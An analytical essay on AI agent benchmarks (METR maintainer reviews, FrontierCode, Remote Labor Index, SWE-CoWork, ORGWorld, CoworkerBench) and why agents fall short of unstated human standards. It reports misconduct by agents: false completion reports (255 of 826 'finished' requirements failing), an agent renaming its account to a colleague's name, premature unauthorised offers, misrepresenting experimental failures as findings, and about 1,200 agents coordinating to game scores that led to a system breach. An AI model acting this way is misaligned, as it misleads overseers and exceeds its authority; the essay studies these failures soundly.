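Maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human changes as they stood and asked for revisions to the other 15 or so, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable. Projects' standards may have risen since then, or different maintainers may care about different details. Either way, even a contributor who had read everything a project had published couldn't be sure of getting a change accepted on the first attempt.

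### Why they said no

METR asked maintainers to give a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't properly fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better automatic tests would catch the first two kinds of failure, but poor quality is harder to test for because the code does what it should.

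The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without really fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate. It progressed largely by producing working changes that failed only on quality, where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality.

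GPT-5's results are the best evidence that writing good code is partly a separate ability from passing tests. Maintainers reviewed 61 test-passing changes by GPT-5, 60 by Claude Opus 4 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models did about equally well by automatic scoring. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

METR also calculated time horizons twice for each model, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

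| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR puts the difference at roughly a factor of seven. A constant difference of that size would delay a forecast by about 20 months if horizons double every seven months, or 11 months if they double every four. The individual figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data, but METR considers the large difference in level robust.

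### Whether the gap is growing

If the same-trend view is right, acceptance by maintainers should improve about as fast as test scores. In METR's data, it improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

The finding that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores calls for caution. It rests on five models, and without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also vary by project. Acceptance improved more slowly than test scores on Sphinx and pytest, by more than 20 points a year, but faster on scikit-learn, by 12 points. For time horizons, the confidence interval on the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, which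 METR says is too wide to take seriously.

Measuring the trend in percentage points can also mislead. Suppose test scores rise from 40% to 60% in a year, and maintainers accept half of the passing changes throughout. Acceptance then rises from 20% to 30%, ten points less than the rise in test scores, even though a passing change is as likely to be accepted as before. A gap like METR's 9.6 points could therefore appear even if quality kept pace with correctness. To show that messy standards increasingly hold AI back, METR would need to find that maintainers are accepting a falling share of passing changes.

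Each agent had one attempt and got no comments, while a human contributor normally revises a change after review, so METR doesn't claim that these models couldn't satisfy maintainers. It also thinks better prompting could remove many of the remaining problems with quality and conventions. In the August study, it noted that a person could fix several of the faults by, for instance, telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation. If one round of comments closed most of the gap, that would support the missing-context view, although the maintainer would still have to read the change and write the comments.

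The study also covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The issues were also small, as the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August study.

### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. The coding company Cognition has instead asked maintainers to write down their standards so that programs can apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, from June. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

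The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It doesn't see the rubric, the list of criteria used to score its work. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning she wouldn't accept a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change is scored on the whole rubric, including lesser criteria such as readability.

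Lu and colleagues use several methods to check the criteria. Ordinary tests show whether the code works. The agent must also write its own tests, and a program checks that they fail on the original, unrepaired code, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. Another program checks that the agent hasn't changed files it had no reason to touch. An AI model adapts a test if a correct solution would fail it only for giving a function a different name, which avoids a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. An AI model also reviews the change for qualities such as readability.

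The blocker in one task was small. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING, which prints the word "warning" followed by a message, and use it everywhere a program issues warnings. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants every line to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly. The user currently sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen.

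An experienced programmer would probably anticipate this. But a real maintainer who noticed it would most likely leave a comment and have a corrected version within the hour. A score of zero therefore understates how useful the work was, as in METR's study, though it is a fair measure of whether the agent can work without supervision.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version in October. The tasks come from more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the task description mentions a bug and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

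Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at the launch and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. The score is the share of attempts that clear every blocker multiplied by the average marks of those attempts, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the model's changes. If the attempts that clear every blocker earn 90% of the marks on average, they make up about 55% of all attempts.

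Weaker models fell further behind in the new version. The open model Kimi K3 scored 10 points lower than Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 28 points lower on version 2.0. Models that look similar on one set of tasks can evidently differ a lot on another. However, the new tasks are larger as well as stricter, so we can't attribute the wider gap to unstated requirements alone.

Outsiders can't easily check the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't train on them. Epoch AI's page on the earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

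### Freelance projects

Software has unusually explicit standards, since developers publish style guides and argue about code in public. Clients who hire an architect or order an advertisement seldom do anything similar. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed, covers work for clients like these. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

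The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. No rubric lists what such a client looks for. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because almost every project failed at the launch. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time.

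Many projects that failed at the launch fell short of standards so basic that no client needs to write them down, such as that a file should open. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, and Scale Labs describes some of this work as "child-like". In 35.7% the work was incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files.

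Scores have since risen quickly.

| When | Best model | Projects a reasonable client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. For November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

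This growth is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the separate-difficulty view, which holds that progress on gradable tasks brings little benefit on work that people judge. The odds of acceptance rose about 27-fold in roughly a year. If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in the same time. The comparison is loose because the launch score amounts to only six projects in 240 and the test conditions became more favorable to the agents. The budget rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision, which the Center for AI Safety says improved the results. That fits METR's suspicion that agents do badly partly because nobody comments on their first draft.

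Clients would notice some of the remaining faults only when they saw the work. In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape. Few clients could have described the right shape in advance.

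The July update found that agents were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer, so METR's method of fitting a time horizon doesn't work on this collection. Agents can't yet transcribe a short piece of music, but they can finish in a few minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

The projects are also tidier than most jobs. Scale Labs left out work that requires direct contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks well-defined and fairly self-contained, so they expect that even high scores would not mean AI could do all of a profession's work. The index is good evidence of how well AI meets unwritten standards of quality, but weak evidence of how it handles the other ways real work is messy.

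### What a rubric makes explicit

A maintainer who writes her standards into a rubric creates a fixed rule for checking answers, but the problem statement is still incomplete unless the agent can read the rubric. A FrontierCode task could therefore still earn a point on METR's list of messiness factors for a partly hidden scoring rule, even if that rule is exact.

Showing the agent the rubric would make the task well posed, and also much easier. An agent that has read "send every line of a long warning through LOG_WARNING" only has to follow the instruction. The maintainer would already have foreseen the problem, which is the part of the work she hoped to delegate. Running the same tasks with and without the blockers in the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from not foreseeing requirements and how much from not carrying out known ones.

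Writing everything down also takes a lot of time. Maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, about 30 times as long as they took to resolve an issue in METR's August study. Some criteria, such as those on formatting and documentation, apply to every change, so a project can put them in its guidelines once. The criterion about long warnings applies to only one change. Rubrics can therefore turn a project's standing conventions into well-posed requirements in a reasonable amount of time, but for one-off judgements it is usually quicker to review the work.

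People discover many of their own standards only when they try to judge work. Lu and colleagues ask each rubric author to play a lazy programmer who tries to get a bad solution past the rubric, and then to write a good solution that differs from the expected one. If the rubric passes the bad solution or rejects the good one, the author revises it.

A rubric can also miss mistakes that its author never imagined. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the report would reject that finding at once, but someone writing a rubric beforehand might not think to forbid it.

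Adding up criteria can also give unacceptable work a fairly high score. The best models in the Epoch AI tests met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Hong and colleagues say that all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement, so the items they met may mostly be the easier ones. FrontierCode's blockers partly solve this problem by reducing the score to zero for a single serious fault. But deciding which faults are serious also requires judgement, and only the person who will use the work can make that decision.

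Some criteria remain vague even when written down. A rubric can include "The code is readable", but a reader has to judge whether the code meets that standard. If that reader is an AI model, it may share the weaknesses of the agent it grades. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four older models. It then passed far too many projects from newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software to notice, and using such software is one of the things agents do worst. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order,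 so it can help track progress even though its absolute scores are wrong.

A rubric also records one person's standard at one time, so an agent could satisfy a real maintainer and fail the rubric, or the reverse. METR's maintainers wanted revisions to about a third of the changes their projects had once accepted. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted because Cognition's reviewers found things to improve.

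Rubrics may matter most to forecasts because companies can train models on them, as they can on anything else a program can grade. METR noted in August 2025 that if AI judges can give useful feedback on documentation and code quality, the gap between automatic scoring and holistic review is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But a model trained against an imperfect judge may learn to score well without doing better work. Researchers could detect this by repeating METR's blind reviews on each new generation of models and checking whether maintainers accept more of the work as rubric scores rise.

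## Working with other people in changing conditions

A rubric stays the same while an agent works, but colleagues may want incompatible things, take hours to answer, or change the plan halfway through. Tests for a single solver, including those used to measure METR's time horizons, leave out all of this. But Thomas Kwa of METR notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once a worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people. In the paper's example, an employee must work out, after a merger, from what date the firm should count some colleagues' years of service. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread among a handbook,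 the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources disagree, some information is confidential, and a deadline limits how long she can wait for replies. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 are described as including any such condition, and work with colleagues is nearly absent.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) was an early exception. Its agents worked in a simulated software firm, where they could message colleagues played by AI models to get information missing from the task. The best agent completed 24% of tasks.

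### One assignment and six colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) makes the search for requirements much harder. Each of its 101 programming assignments uses a different real software project and puts the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have separate responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, describes a typical assignment. The agent gets a brief of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can read a project board, old versions of documents, chat logs and earlier code changes, and the important requirements are spread among about six colleagues. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

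In a hypothetical assignment of this kind, the agent might have to build a feature that lets customers pause a subscription. The brief leaves out the length of the pause. An old chat message gives it as 60 days, but the product manager has since changed it to 90. An engineer in billing knows that invoices already sent must remain valid, and the head of support knows that annual customers can't pause. When the agent asks the engineer, he replies that he is busy and will look at it later. The agent has to remember to ask him again, notice that the chat message is out of date, write and test the code, and leave a note listing what it has finished. Hidden tests then check each requirement, including any that the agent never discovered.

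The assignment counts as complete only if all the tests pass. The results below count the tests that fail on the old code and should pass after the change. In a second experiment, the researchers gave two of the models every requirement at the start.

| Model | Tests passed | Assignments completed, out of 101 | Tests passed with all requirements given | Assignments completed with all requirements given |
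|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 8 | 79% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 7 | not tried | not tried |
| Seed Evolving | 39% | 1 | about 55% | 1 |

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for that item, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and obtained about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

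Opus 5.5 also failed to carry out requirements it had learned. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew but failed to implement correctly. In 49 runs, it stopped with work still to do. Of 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

These results partly support both the missing-context view and the separate-difficulty view. Giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements recovered 16 of the 37 percentage points it had lost, or 43% of its failed tests. That is close to the 44% of Opus 5.5's traceable failures that occurred outside the implementation. Missing information therefore explains somewhat less than half of the failed tests, but none of the unfinished assignments, because supplying it didn't raise the number completed.

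The false reports also make partial success less useful. A colleague who takes over a change that is two-thirds correct could save a lot of time if she knew which third to repair. But if nearly a third of the items marked as finished don't work, she has to check them all.

### From 90% of the parts to 12% of the wholes

Grading that requires every part to be right turns high success on parts into low success on wholes. If a job has n parts, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole job right with probability

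p^n

For example, 0.9^20 is about 0.12, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of the parts completes only 12% of 20-part jobs.

| Success on each part | Jobs with 5 parts | Jobs with 20 parts | Jobs with 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Steady progress on the parts of a job can look like sudden progress on the whole job. If a job has 20 parts and every part must succeed, an agent that improves from 90% to 99% on each part goes from completing one job in eight to four in five. A very low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that useful performance is many years away.

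The formula assumes that every part is equally hard, that failures on different parts are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. In practice, failures often cluster. Suppose an agent gets every part right on half of its 20-part jobs and has an 80% chance of getting each part right on the rest. It averages 90% on parts, but it completes about 51% of jobs, rather than the 12% the formula gives. If it made exactly two mistakes in every job, it would also average 90% on parts but complete no jobs. An average of 90% on parts is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 90%.

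Other tests show a similar gap between meeting some requirements and meeting all of them. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that coding agents scored an average of 78.1% on Stripe's test of payment software work, but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs. An agent with a 78.1% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five about as often, since 0.781^5 is about 0.29. The gap was wider on AA-Briefcase, a test built on weeks-long office projects with thousands of scattered messages and files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

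GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of the tests on SWE-CoWork but completed only 8% of the assignments. We would expect this if each assignment had five or six independent parts, each with a 63% chance of success (0.63^5.5 ≈ 0.08). With extra information, its test score rose to 79%, which by the same rule should have raised completed assignments to about 27% (0.79^5.5 ≈ 0.27). It still completed 8%, so the extra information must have helped mostly on assignments that then failed for other reasons.

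The most likely reason for the 8% figure is the amount of code. Few agents or people write 3,000 lines without a mistake that some test will catch. Faulty tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, could have the same effect. Either way, the figure mainly reflects long programming jobs with strict grading, so we can't treat it as a measure of how badly agents work with colleagues.

### A nine-hour workday

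*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) appeared less than three weeks after SWE-CoWork and gives a much more favourable picture of the best agents. Each of its 56 simulated workdays lasts nine hours and is set in a company with nine business systems and 15 colleagues. The company handbook runs to 29 documents (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). The agent handles routine requests while running a project across several departments, and only its colleagues can complete the project's subtasks. It must follow company procedures through a series of dependent steps and reorder its work as new events arrive, while still doing what it has already promised.

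A program checks the agent's results, timing and actions, and a workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%.

Both benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring and simulated colleagues, so something else must explain the difference between 70% and 8%. Part of the explanation is that different models lead the two tests. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) ran all four leaders on *CoworkerBench*, a third simulated workplace, which allows a rough comparison. At the highest effort tested, Fable 5.2 solved 57.3% of its tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.3%, GPT-6 Astra 50.0% and Opus 5.5 47.0%. These gaps are too small to explain the whole difference between 70% and 8%.

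The standard for completing a task matters far more. An ORGWorld agent has to get the right things done in the right order without breaking a rule. A SWE-CoWork agent has to do that and also write a large piece of software that passes hidden tests. If an ORGWorld workday had 20 independent requirements, Fable 5.2 would need to meet each of them about 98% of the time to solve 69.6% of the days. That rate is plausible for filing a request correctly but much less so for writing a substantial block of new code.

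ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork also differ in how much the agent has to find out by asking. In ORGWorld, the handbook contains the procedures, and Barres et al. describe the colleagues as having scripted lines. The agent needs them mainly to do things. In SWE-CoWork, it needs colleagues to explain what to build, and they answer freely but only about what they know. Having to ask for requirements surely lowers the test scores, but the experiment with complete requirements suggests that it explains little of the low completion rate.

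ORGWorld is therefore the better evidence about coordination, and it suggests that agents can work with other people through a day of changing conditions. But failing on three days in ten would be a poor record for an employee, and most models do much worse, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal for this kind of work.

### Handovers and interruptions

People often take over work that someone else began. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests AI agents on this with 37 requests in continuing software projects. Before acting on a new request, the agent has to work out what was requested earlier and what state the project is in. Given the project's full history, six combinations of model and software completed an average of 5% of the requests. The best combination, which used GPT-6 Astra, completed four of the 37 (11%).

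The researchers also tried giving agents only the parts of the history that a filter selected as relevant, and the average fell to 2.7%. This drop is too small to show that filtering does harm, and the filter may have removed facts that mattered. But filtering should have helped if the main trouble were finding a few important facts in a long record, so the result doesn't support the idea that a shorter record would solve the problem.

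AI agents do worse with several jobs at once, at least by the share of tasks they complete. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, three agent systems completed 16.7% of their tasks when they had 12 and 8.7% when they had 46. Microsoft attributes such failures partly to memory filling up and to details of one task interfering with another. But the agents finished more work under the heavier load, about four tasks instead of two, so part of the drop may only mean that they had less time for each task.

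An agent also has to notice when it has misunderstood the situation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it addressed the question to Alex but sent it to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person would probably have tried another way of reaching Alex within a few minutes.

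Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The error that led to failure typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents later saw evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved answering questions rather than office work, and an AI model did the annotation. Still, the same pattern would cause problems in a workplace, where a new message often matters because it contradicts what everyone believed.

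### Decisions that belong to someone else

*CoworkerBench* comes closest to isolating organisational difficulty, because its designers kept the technical work easy. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent one position in a small organisation for a day, with mail, chat, a calendar and the files a new employee would get. The 482 colleagues each have their own role, authority and goals.

In one task, the agent is programming director at a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and an advertiser loses her airtime. The agent has to rebuild the schedule and tell everyone affected. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, it may not offer her another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the benchmark, did this task three times. It passed all 12 checks in one run. In the other two it offered the slot too early,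 and in one of these it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it.

Even an ordinary email can be hard to undo, and METR counts that difficulty as one of its messiness factors. Because of the mistake here, the sales manager must now either honour an offer she didn't make or disappoint a customer.

Barres and colleagues grouped the benchmark's 566 checks by what makes them difficult. One category, "discretion and fairness", covers keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly.

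| Kind of check | Average of eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion and fairness | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3% | 74.1% |

The gap between the first row and the others partly reflects the design, since the researchers chose easy technical work and looked for hard organisational situations. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The table therefore doesn't show that organisational work is harder for AI in general, but it is evidence that agents can finish the technical part of a job and still fail the job. When the strongest agents failed a run on a task with both kinds of check, they passed every technical check 79% of the time.

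Missing information doesn't explain these failures well, because each check is tied to a place where the agent could have learned what was expected. When models reasoned for longer, cases where they failed to do something required fell by 30%, but cases where they did something they should have held back from fell by only 10%.

Barres and colleagues put 54 professionals in the agent's position, some with an AI assistant, and they had trouble too. On the 27 tasks with directly comparable grades, the average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks and 21 on most organisational ones, but by only one on discretion and fairness, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The comparison favours the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed. The participants explained 286 of the checks they had missed,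 and thought they would definitely or probably have met 204 of them in their own jobs. If they are right, much of their shortfall came from being new and rushed, as the missing-context view predicts.

The results across models give some support to each of the other two views. Overall scores rise closely with general capability, as measured by an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (a correlation of 0.93 over nine models), which fits the same-trend view. Keeping confidences follows the index much less closely, with a correlation of 0.30 over 15 models, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. Between the three weakest configurations and the three strongest, the failure rate fell by about a third on the checks on confidences, from 48% to 31%, and by more than two-thirds on the other checks, from 28% to 8%.

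This is some of the best evidence for a separate difficulty, though it concerns one narrow ability and rests on 36 checks. It also compares models at roughly one date, so it can't show whether discretion improves more slowly over time.

Reliability matters more when colleagues act on each message as it arrives. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68% of the tasks on a single run, 84% at least once in three runs, and 50% all three times. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would have solved 97% at least once and 32% every time. So it nearly always handles some tasks and nearly always gets others wrong, which is useful to an employer who can find out which are which. But on about a third of the tasks, its success varied from run to run.

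### How well simulated colleagues stand in for people

All these results depend on artificial colleagues. GPT-5.6 Terra plays every colleague in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers didn't study whether real colleagues would answer differently. *Harder Than the Task* treats it as an open question whether AI models can validly replace people in such tests.

*CoworkerBench* tested its simulated colleagues more carefully than most benchmarks do. In 23 of 798 graded runs, a colleague broke its instructions in a way that could have affected a grading check. The paper also compared three AI models in the role of the colleagues on 30 tasks and found no significant change in the agents' scores. The results therefore don't depend much on which of these models plays the part. This doesn't show that any of them behaves like a person, because all three may be more polite and patient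 than real colleagues.

The professionals, who are better judges of realism, gave the workdays an average of 3.8 out of 5 for it and rated 172 of 254 at 4 or 5. Reviewers who only read the tasks found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. These ratings make it unlikely that the situations are absurd, but a believable office can still be easier or harder to work in than a real one.

The bias could go in either direction. Barres and colleagues warn that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than people. A real engineer who has already answered four questions from an agent that morning may ignore the fifth, and people will share fewer secrets with an agent that has leaked one. A one-day test that starts fresh each time leaves out these consequences.

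On the other hand, real colleagues help without being asked. In *CoworkerBench*, a simulated colleague acts only when something the agent does reaches it or the script gives it a turn. A real sales manager might hear about the schedule change from the newsroom and call the programming director before any email goes out. People in an office catch many of each other's mistakes this way, and a simulation that omits it will make some agents look more dangerous than they would be in practice.

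### Evidence from real workplaces

Field evidence could settle which bias is larger, but there is still very little of it about agents as colleagues. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with tasks built from real sessions in which agents read a company's files, used its tools and produced business documents. The requests are therefore realistic, but a benchmark made from past sessions can't show how the people involved would have reacted to a different answer, or what problems it would have caused them.

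Neither METR's productivity trial nor the Remote Labor Index tested how agents work with colleagues. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues observe that the economic effects of AI have so far been smaller and less even than the pace of model development would lead one to expect. They offer organisational difficulty as one possible explanation. Slow adoption, cost and regulation could produce the same pattern, so it is at most weak evidence that organisational difficulty is the cause.

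Agents have shown in the real world that they can coordinate with each other. The same paper cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised through an unauthorised message board to try to game their scores, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. So if agents struggle in an office, it isn't because they can't divide up work and pass messages. But those agents shared a goal, whereas a programming director has to deal with an advertiser and a sales manager who want different things.

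A firm could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. It could assign incoming requests at random to an agent or an employee, have a manager approve every outgoing message from either, and record how often she stops one and why. Approval would prevent most of the damage from a premature promise, but it would slow the work down. The manager would also need to know who had the authority to make each promise, and the advertiser's case suggests this is easy to miss. Five AI models read the runs without seeing the checks, and all of them approved both days on which GPT-6.2 Astra had made the offer, every time they were asked.
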